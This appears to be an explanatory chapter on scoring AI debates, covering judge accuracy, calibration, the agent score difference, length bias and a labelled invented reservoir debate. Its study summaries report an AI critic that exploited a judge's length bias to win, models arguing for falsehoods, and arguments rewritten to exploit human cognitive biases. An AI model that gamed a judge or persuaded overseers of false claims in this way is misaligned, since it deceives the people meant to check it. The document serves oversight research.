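# Measuring whether a debate between AI systems made argumentative progress

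## What is an AI debate, and what could count as progress in one?

In an AI debate, two or more AI systems take turns arguing about a question. The systems are usually large language models, which are programs that write replies in ordinary language, and the record of what they write is called the transcript. Some researchers run debates to help a person or a weaker AI system decide which of two answers to believe, while others want the debating systems to improve their own answers. Argumentative progress is a change during the debate that leaves the question better argued. Judging whether a transcript contains such progress is much harder than measuring its length.

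### Oversight debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They observed that a person can show a system how to do some tasks, and can recognise success in others without being able to do them, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out those flaws, but its criticism may also be mistaken and need to be criticised in turn, which eventually leads to a debate.

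In an oversight debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers so that a less capable or less informed judge can decide between them. In the simplest version, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's win is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

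The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and systems that practise against each other should gradually adopt it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in a given setting. Theorists have also found problems with the claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reviews work on one of these, the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

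"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bali is ahead. The first system replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objection and reply until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, without listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or Alaska's summer weather.

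Irving and colleagues also describe an idealised debate in which anyone could see the progress. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie in an enormous range. One system states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent names that half. The first system then splits the disputed half in the same way. After n exchanges, a range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers shrinks to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

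Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, gives the general form of this advantage. Let H be a judge that can run only quick checks (in the technical sense, checks whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question). If a single system offers an answer x to a question q, the judge can confirm it when

∃x H(q, x),

that is, when there is some x that passes the check. These are the problems of the class NP. An opponent with one reply, y, changes the condition to

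∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

so that x must survive every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question, perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In theory, then, extra turns give a debate more reach. The result assumes flawless debaters, and its inventors call it an analogy. An argument about public policy has no shrinking range of numbers to show how far the parties have come.

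Later researchers have changed the rules in ways that affect scoring. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and both could choose the same one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead assigned one debater a true statement and the other a false one, and gave each three turns of at most 100 words. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to a judge for one answer, right or wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one system propose a solution and a second decide whether to agree with it. Researchers have also begun using oversight debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with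 a weaker model's votes as the reward.

### Multi-agent debate

The other line of research has no weak supervisor. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of a language model the same question, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked each for an updated answer. They repeated this over several rounds, until the copies usually agreed on an answer.

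One of their problems concerns a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 gems and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the other's working, the first copy corrected its count of rubies but miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round. With three copies and two rounds, the method raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8%.

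In multi-agent debate, several models read one another's arguments and revise their own answers, often with no separate judge. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition of the term. Of the 151 set-ups they counted, 52.3% reached the final answer collectively, for instance by a vote, while 39.1% left it to a judge. Purpose therefore separates multi-agent debate from oversight debate better than the presence of a judge does. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes the two this way, with oversight debate meant to inform someone else's decision and multi-agent debate meant to improve the debaters' joint answer.

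The difference in purpose changes what counts as a good move. Suppose the system that proposed Alaska in the holiday debate had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues hold that it should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. In a multi-agent debate, the designers might want the system to change its mind this way.

### Why score the transcript as well as the verdict

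Most evaluations look at the outcome, meaning whether the judge picked the right answer or the group reached it. This is sensible when someone knows the right answer and only needs to know whether a method finds it. In that case, scoring the transcript is largely optional.

Debate is most useful on questions with no answer key, which makes it hard to evaluate. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with checkable answers so that they could measure the effect of training. They note that tasks such as open-ended research or summarizing long documents have no answer key, and that if one existed, it would be used instead of an AI judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual workaround, which is to withhold information from the judge. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge does not see, and the experimenters know the answer throughout. This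 tests the method but gives no way to score a debate on a question whose answer nobody knows.

A judge may also reach the correct verdict for reasons unrelated to the debate. The judge may have known the answer beforehand, which is why Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's belief before showing the arguments. Or the judge may respond to something other than the quality of the arguments. When Kenton and colleagues first trained a critic without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's length bias, the tendency to favour longer text even when the extra words add nothing useful.

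Finally, a single verdict on the whole transcript doesn't show which turns led to it. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance, although the theory predicts more benefit from longer debates. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, therefore measures the transcript itself to see whether later turns develop new arguments or restate earlier claims in new words.

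### Five senses of progress

"The debate made progress" can mean at least five things. They often occur together, which makes it easy to measure one and report another.

In oversight debate, the natural measure of progress is whether the judge ends up closer to the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. They write that the debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. This measure depends on the judge as much as on the arguments. A judge may move towards the truth because the right side sounded confident, or may be too stubborn to respond to an excellent rebuttal.

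Progress could mean that new arguments appeared. This can be measured by counting argument units, each of which is one distinct claim or reason taken from a turn. New wording doesn't reliably indicate a new argument because, as Lai points out, a speaker can avoid every earlier phrase and still return to the same claim, mechanism or tradeoff. A debater can also make a new argument every turn without bringing the judge any nearer the answer, if all of them are irrelevant or false.

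A new argument does not necessarily change the standing of the main claim, which is whether, or how strongly, the claim is acceptable given all the attacks and supports stated so far. In the holiday debate, the passport objection rules Bali out, and the expedited service makes it acceptable again. A remark about Bali's beaches would have been just as new, but it would not have made Bali acceptable again because the passport objection would still be unanswered. Standing also differs from the judge's opinion, because it depends on what the debaters have said and how their arguments bear on one another. A judge who missed the line about the expedited service would still believe that Bali was ruled out.

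Progress can also mean that the debaters raised and answered the important objections. A debate can go back and forth over minor points while nobody raises the objection that should decide the question, or while one side raises it and the other changes the subject. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, argue that standard multi-agent debate is weak here because every model sees every answer, but none has the job of finding the error in a particular one. In their method, each model writes advice to each of the others before any of them revises its answer, so four models send twelve separate messages a round. The advice may support the other model's reasoning as well as attack it. Across three sets of test questions, this raised the average accuracy of the individual models by 3.62 percentage points over the standard method.

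In the last sense, debaters make progress if one of them changes position for good reason, or if they isolate a crux, a point of disagreement whose settlement would change at least one side's answer. The term is familiar from *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017), which describes a technique where people who disagree look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that is crucial to what each of them believes. Two people who differ over school uniforms might discover that each would change their mind if they turned out to be wrong about whether uniforms reduce bullying. They still disagree, but they now know what to look up.

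Changes of position need careful interpretation as evidence of progress. Qian ran debates on 50 opinion questions and varied the tone of the instructions. With friendly instructions, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the models, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% with hostile ones. Yet debaters' final answers matched their first ones over 90% of the time for every combination of models. Bao and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which models abandon a correct initial answer because most of the others disagree, so consensus grows as the reasoning gets worse.

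*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) makes some of these distinctions precise with a formal model. In the model, a position marks every proposition under discussion as true or false, so three propositions allow eight positions. The argument "p, therefore q" then rules out the two positions on which p is true and q is false. A debater who holds either one must move to the nearest remaining position, and everyone else keeps their position. A valid new argument may therefore rule out no position that anyone holds. Some debaters in the model mostly make arguments of this kind, reasoning from premises that one party rejects to conclusions that the other already accepts, so nobody ever has to change their mind in response.

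Handfield and colleagues score the truth of the debaters' beliefs separately from their agreement with each other, since two debaters can agree on something false. Their framework comes from the philosopher Gregor Betz, whose book *Debate Dynamics* also treats agreement and truth as separate questions. The model can't represent the expedited passport service making Bali an option again, because it doesn't allow a later argument to bring back a position that an earlier one ruled out.

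### The reservoir debate

The following debate is invented, including the reservoirs and all the figures. It is short enough to read in full, and the different scoring methods can all be tested on it. The question is "Did the treatment cause the fall in algae?" System A argues that it did, and System B argues that it did not. Within the example, the true answer is no, but the measurements and dates are accurate, and water does flow between the two reservoirs as System A says. The labels give the speaker and the turn, so A2 is System A's second turn.

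A1 is 60 words long and rests on the order of events:

> The treatment caused the fall in algae. Operators treated the reservoir on 1 June, and over the next four weeks the algae count in its water fell by 40%. When algae decline after a treatment meant to kill them, the treatment is the obvious reason.

In B1, which takes 40 words, System B offers a comparison:

> The treatment did not cause the fall. The algae count in a nearby untreated reservoir fell by 38% at about the same time, so the algae here would probably have declined about as much without treatment.

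System A then speaks at length. A2 has 220 words:

> The operators treated the reservoir on 1 June, and over the next four weeks the algae fell by 40%, a substantial decline. The treatment is designed to reduce algae, and the fall came after it, as we would expect if the treatment were responsible. The judge should therefore conclude that the treatment caused the fall.

B2, at 150 words, goes back to the comparison:

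> The comparison with the nearby reservoir settles this question. Nobody treated that reservoir, yet its algae count fell by 38% at about the same time as the count in the treated reservoir fell by 40%. A fall of about that size can happen without treatment, so the algae in the treated reservoir would in all likelihood have declined by a similar amount if the operators had left the water alone. The judge should conclude that the treatment did not cause the fall.

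Only in A3, a turn of 50 words, does System A respond to the comparison:

> The second reservoir is not a fair comparison. A channel carries water into it from the treated reservoir, so the treated water reached the algae there too. The 38% fall is therefore another effect of the treatment, and the comparison gives no reason to doubt my first argument.

System B closes the debate with the 60 words of B3:

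> The flow of treated water cannot explain the fall in the second reservoir. Weekly counts show that the algae there began to decline in mid-May, two weeks before the operators treated anything. Something else was reducing the algae, and the second reservoir is still a fair comparison.

The two longest turns, A2 and B2, add no new fact, reason or objection. A2 repeats that the algae fell by 40% after the treatment and never mentions the second reservoir, which System B has just brought up. B2 repeats the comparison from B1 at almost four times the length. Together they take up 370 of the transcript's 580 words.

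## What does a judge's accuracy show about a debate?

A judge's accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer. System B is right in the reservoir debate, so a judge scores one for siding with it and zero for siding with System A. Random guessing would be right about half the time on two-answer questions, so a single correct verdict is little evidence of anything, and measuring accuracy usefully takes dozens or hundreds of debates.

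### Accuracy, gain and calibration

Little of a judge's accuracy may come from the arguments it reads. Carro and colleagues recorded judges' beliefs before each debate about little-known scientific and technological developments. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, picked the true statement 92.9% of the time before reading the debates and 96.0% of the time afterward. The debates therefore added at most about three points to its accuracy, and a difference that small could be chance. For this reason, experimenters often report the gain over the judge's earlier answer.

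A gain in accuracy also needs a comparison, because a judge might learn just as much from one well-informed system as from two opposed ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The consultant could write twice as much per round as a single debater, so that judges in both conditions had the same amount to read. They intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, where a system learns to sound right to people who cannot check what it tells them. If debate and consultancy raise accuracy equally, then adding an opponent did not make the judges more accurate.

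Accuracy also doesn't distinguish hesitant verdicts from confident ones. Many experimenters therefore ask judges for probabilities and test their calibration. A calibrated judge who claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. To measure the expected calibration error, experimenters sort the judgments into bands of stated confidence, find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgments in its band. Good calibration doesn't show that a judge has learned anything, because a judge who answers "50%" to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes.

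The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth,

(p − o)<sup>2</sup>,

where p is the judge's probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better. A judge who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says fifty-fifty scores 0.25 either way. The score also gives judges no reason to misreport. If a judge believes that "yes" has probability q but reports p, the expected score is

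q(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)p<sup>2</sup> = (p − q)<sup>2</sup> + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q.

### Scoring the reservoir debate turn by turn

Suppose a judge of the reservoir debate gives a probability of "yes" before the debate starts and after each turn. The true answer is no, so each Brier score is the square of the probability given.

| After | Probability of "yes" | Brier score | Change in score |
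|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| A1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | +0.24 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.33 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.09 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | +0.20 |
| B3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.32 |

From start to finish, the score improves by 0.21. That modest net change is what remains of 0.74 of improvement and 0.53 of deterioration.

A2 and B2 only repeat earlier points, but both move the judge. A2 shifts the judge's probability ten points toward System A, and B2 returns it to its value after B1. The net change doesn't show these shifts, and a turn-by-turn score would credit B2 with an improvement for restating B1.

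The figures for A3 are misleading in a different way. They make it look like a bad turn because it moves the judge from the right side to the wrong one. But A3 contains the only objection to the comparison with the second reservoir, and the objection is reasonable because treated water does flow there. Without A3, System B would have had no reason to bring up the weekly counts, which are the best evidence in the debate. A judge who moved to 0.6 after reading A3 was responding sensibly to the arguments so far.

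The result also depends on where the debate stops. The verdict would have been wrong after A3 and is right after B3. But at B3 the judge has just changed sides and System A gets no chance to reply, which is close to the warning sign Irving and colleagues described, a judge who is still changing sides when the debate ends. The stopping point causes errors in real debates too. Michael and colleagues found that in human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, 25% of the judges had stopped after a single round and 8% had stopped immediately after switching sides.

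### The agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure if the purpose of oversight is to reward AI systems for being honest. Its counterexample is OpenTrust, a procedure in which an AI system chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be over 90% accurate without providing any oversight.

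They propose comparing what a system earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood. Let p<sub>T</sub> be the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing a system argue for it, and p<sub>F</sub> the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing a system argue for that one instead. The agent score difference is

log p<sub>T</sub> − log p<sub>F</sub>.

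The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. Logarithms become infinite when a judge assigns an answer zero probability, so in practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer a version based on the Brier score. Their formula simplifies to 2(p<sub>T</sub> − p<sub>F</sub>), which is 0.4 in this example.

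On the reservoir question, A1 by itself brings the judge to 0.7 for the false answer. Suppose that B1 by itself would have brought the same judge to 0.8 for the true one. With a lone advocate the difference is then log 0.8 − log 0.7, or about 0.13, and a system that wanted the judge's approval would do almost as well by arguing for the falsehood. At the end of the full debate the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer and 0.2 to the false one, and the difference is 1.39. (This treats one transcript as both runs, which is strictly correct only when identical debaters write at the same time. Here System B has the last word, so a careful experimenter would also run the debate with the sides exchanged.)

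The agent score difference is most useful for comparing debate with other procedures. For simultaneous debates between identical systems, it is equivalent to scoring the judge, so it adds nothing when comparing such debates with each other. In a small trial on 100 questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate had the highest agent score difference of the procedures they tested. Consultancy did worse than having the judge work alone. The number of turns made no significant difference, though they note that the problems may have been too simple for longer debates to help. The trial also prompted models to act honestly or dishonestly, which may not resemble how a system behaves when it has its own reasons to deceive.

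### The early experiments

The early evidence for debate came from questions about stories that the judge could not read. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly university debaters to argue about science-fiction stories and let them show the judge short verified quotations. Judges reached 84% accuracy after debate and 74% after consultancy, in which one debater argued without an opponent. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy was 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy, so having an opponent did not help.

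Michael and colleagues also recorded the judge's probabilities every round and scored the final one with a logarithm, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who answered "fifty-fifty" at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three conditions ran from −1.16 to −1.24. Judges in those three conditions were right at least 74% of the time, yet on average they scored worse than if they had answered "fifty-fifty" at the start, because they lost points for extra rounds and for being confidently wrong.

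In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help, while model judges did so 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that persuasive skill can help a judge when the debater faces an opponent. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words because model judges favour longer arguments.

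In both experiments the judge could not see the story, so a debater could help just by quoting the right passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the answer the consultant argued for. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate had mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

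This exposed a weakness in consultancy as a baseline. When consultants are assigned answers, half of them argue for the wrong one, and the judge hears nobody else. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, following Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, point out that beating this baseline shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Some later experimenters have therefore let the consultant choose its answer. They have also paid more attention to judges' prior beliefs, which hardly mattered when the questions were about fictional stories the judges hadn't read.

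### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 judges with strong views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, to decide whether factual claims about the disease were true. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In consultancies, one copy acted as a consultant. Judges could ask questions in both. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

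The small fall under consultancy combines two large effects. By Rahman and colleagues' counts, judges chose the right answer in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and in about 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. Untruthful consultants therefore persuaded the judge about 63% of the time. Treating the two persuasion rates, 84% and 63%, as probabilities gives a rough agent score difference of 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.85 for the debates, where the true side won 70.1% of the verdicts and the false side 29.9%.

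Mainstream judges finished 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, mostly because they were talked out of correct answers less often (in 8.6% of their debates and 22.9% of their consultancies). For sceptical judges the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be chance. In the conference version, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues report an overall advantage of 4–10%.

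Debate also produced the better Brier score, 0.231 against 0.335. Neither is impressive, since a judge who said "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. If the judges in the debate condition had kept their verdicts but given each one 70% confidence, they would have scored about 0.21, better than with their own confidence ratings. They were right more often than before, but they couldn't tell very well which of their verdicts to trust.

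Carro and colleagues had 507 people, split across five conditions, each judge one debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The 16-point gain is the largest of the recent results for individual human judges, but the debate group started below chance and finished not far above it. Some of the improvement might have happened without the debate, because people who are partly guessing tend to move back towards 50% when asked again. Still, the finding agrees in direction with that of Rahman and colleagues, and it comes from different topics and much newer debaters (copies of Claude Opus 4.5).

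AI judges did not benefit in the same way. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of these facts from training. The following table compares the main results.

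| Study and judges | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people judging human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, people judging GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 88% (60% with no help) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI models | 76% (48% with no help) | 54% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
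| Carro and colleagues, people | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.0% (85.3% before) | 76.6% (84.4% before) |

The rows differ in their questions, debaters and judges, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues used programming tasks and visual logic puzzles, and gave the judge the whole problem and a proposed solution. Their consultant defended a solution it had produced itself, so it wasn't handicapped by having to argue for an assigned wrong answer. In the debates, a critic also assessed the solution.

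*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy because a judge can achieve respectable accuracy by approving every solution. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when applying the label with the share of cases deserving that label that the judge catches. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

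A commenter there pointed out that macro-F1 has its own problem. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves at random half the time scores 0.5, and one who approves at random 90% of the time scores about 0.4. A procedure that only made judges approve less often could therefore look informative. The error rates suggest that debate did more than this, since judges who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more right solutions as well as more wrong ones. In the pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while their rate of rejecting right ones stayed about the same.

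Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and where the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. Replying to a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that their format isn't adversarial because the critic is free to agree. The result is good evidence for giving a judge an independent critic, and weaker evidence for making two systems argue against each other. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine less structured debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

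### From accuracy to progress

The experiments give several reasons to be cautious about treating a judge's improved accuracy after a debate as evidence that the debate left the question better argued.

Judges can be right for bad reasons. Elasky and colleagues checked whether judges who reached correct verdicts had worked through the problem themselves. gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that debate did not help, had done so for 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy and 31% after debate. After debate it mostly took the critic's word instead of checking, yet its macro-F1 barely changed. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of wrong verdicts in their human debates and found that some judges had relied on superficial behaviour or rhetorical style. They did not label the correct verdicts, so some of the 84% that were correct may rest on the same grounds. Likewise, a judge in the reservoir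 debate could finish at 0.2 because System B spoke last, and would get the same Brier score as one who finished there after understanding why the mid-May decline mattered.

A good argument can also fail to move the judge. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A measure based on the verdict counts such a debate as a failure, even though the argument is in the transcript. The judge may also have had little left to learn. Someone who knew that algae often decline in late spring might start the reservoir debate at 0.2 and finish at 0.2, for a gain of zero from the same six turns that moved another judge from 0.25 to 0.04.

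Carro and colleagues produced this kind of dependence on purpose. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic and gave them the same set of debates. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among copies with false ones, while the average across both groups hardly changed. Since both groups read the same transcripts, the difference between them came entirely from the judges.

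Very different transcripts can yield similar judge accuracy. Accuracy was 84% for human debates and 78% for GPT-4 debates, which were not significantly different. Yet 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the human debaters, and judges rated GPT-4 much lower for engaging with the other side's arguments (1.6 against 2.5 on a five-point scale). Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped, so those verdicts would look much the same whether the rebuttals were good or bad.

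An advocate of oversight debate can reply that only reaching the truth matters, and that better-looking arguments are at most a means to it. On this view, if judges are 90% accurate after a dull, repetitive debate and 70% accurate after a probing one, a supervisor should choose the dull one, and there is no reason to include rebuttals if they never change a verdict.

The reply seems right if the aim is to choose between procedures for questions like those already tested. It is less convincing for new questions, which are the reason for developing the procedure. A judge who repeats the critic's claims may score as well as one who checks them, until they reach a subject on which the critic is unreliable and only checking gives some protection against its errors. The judge's reasons for a verdict therefore matter even to someone who cares only about whether the verdict is true.

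When the correct answers are unknown, a judge's confidence can partly indicate which judgments are accurate. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments of people who had read debates and kept only those made with at least 75% confidence, which raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. At a threshold of 85%, accuracy reached 75.0%, but barely a quarter of the judgments remained. They needed the correct answers to measure this relationship, and a supervisor facing a new kind of question would have to assume that it still held.

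Without knowing the correct answer, we can't tell whether the judge's Brier score rose or fell during a debate. If the treatment had caused the fall in algae, but the reservoir debate and the judge's probabilities were unchanged, the judge's scores would be 0.25, 0.09, 0.36, 0.25, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.64, and the same debate would count as having badly misled the judge.

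## How far does length sway human and model judges?

Turn A2 of the reservoir debate takes 220 words to repeat System A's opening argument, and the judge moves from 0.4 to 0.5 after reading it. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a likely explanation, since the extra words add nothing. But repetition may persuade people at any length, and a judge unsure about the second reservoir might have drifted back to 0.5 anyway. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to shorten A2 without changing its content and show each version to different judges.

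Most of the evidence about length is harder to interpret, because longer texts often contain more argument. Giving a second reason or answering an objection usually takes more words. A judge who picks the longer text 60% of the time may be biased toward length or just picking the better text.

### Separating length from content

Experimenters who know the right answers can check whether a judge does worse when the shorter text is right. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, did this with models that read two answers to a question about an image and pick the better one. They define length bias as

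accuracy when the longer answer is correct − accuracy when the shorter answer is correct.

The gap is 100 points for a judge who always picks the longer answer and near zero for one who ignores length, whether or not that judge is good at the task. On one of the two benchmarks Zou and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 32.9 points.

In the reservoir debate, System A writes 330 words and System B, the correct side, writes 250. The judge finishes at 0.2 for "yes", so it correctly favours "no", and the debate would count in the judge's favour even though A2 had moved it the wrong way. The gap is informative only over many debates, some where the shorter side is correct and some where the longer side is.

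The formula has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the answer key. Zou and colleagues used human preferences as the key, so the human gap is zero by definition. If people also favour longer answers, the formula measures only how much a model's bias exceeds theirs. Second, the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. For example, a long wrong answer might be more tempting than a short one for reasons unrelated to its length.

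The other approach is to build pairs of texts and control what the extra words contain. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had a model expand one short answer to each of 50 questions, adding elaboration but no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. An unbiased judge should call such a pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter, so it runs from −1 to 1.

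Padded pairs can't show whether a judge recognises useful length. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs, each made by cutting a thorough answer of about 485 words to around 40% of its length. The longer answer in these pairs is more complete, so the judge should prefer it. Only a judge who responds to content should do well on both the padded and the truncated pairs. A judge who prefers long texts will pass the truncation test but fail the padding test. A judge who pays attention to neither length nor content will show no preference between padded and unpadded answers, but will do no better than chance on the truncated pairs.

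The same test works on a debate. An experimenter could pad B1 from 40 words to 160 by restating the 38% figure, and a judge who attends to content should still give a verdict near 0.4. The experimenter could also delete the weekly counts from B3. If the verdict still fell to 0.2, the counts, which are the best evidence in the debate, had made no difference to it.

### How people respond

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length in actual debates. They had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and each spoke three times. Judges earned a small bonus for choosing correctly.

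In most of the debates, the experimenters had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a particular weakness in human judgment. Depending on the weakness, the model made the text longer, added impressive jargon, used logical fallacies, or kept returning to a fact from the opening as a point of reference. The opponent's turns stayed the same. The rewritten side was the truthful one in half of these debates, so if judges generally preferred it, the reason couldn't be that it was right more often.

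The longer version moved verdicts 11.1 percentage points towards the side that used it. This is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it had the longer version and how often they chose it when its opponent did. Only 72 people read one of these debates, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3 points, so the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It missed by a wide margin after Liu and colleagues corrected for having tested four manipulations.

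Only the pooled effect was significant, at 8.6 points with an interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with no evidence of a real difference between them, so the fact that length had the highest estimate means little. The pooled figure is decent evidence that people respond to how a debater presents a case, but most of its data comes from debates in which nobody tried to exploit length.

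Even a clear preference for the longer version would not have shown length bias in the strict sense, because that version also contained a second reason. In one example from the instructions, the short version of a case against Daniel links him to the garden through muddy footprints. The long version adds that someone had broken the latch on the rear gate and that a witness had seen Daniel near it. This extra evidence would give a judge good reason to find the longer case more convincing.

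Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on judges. They had six language models judge each rewritten debate and kept it only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't estimate the effect of using one of these styles without such screening. They may be closer to the effect of training debaters to win, since training also favors whatever persuades the judge.

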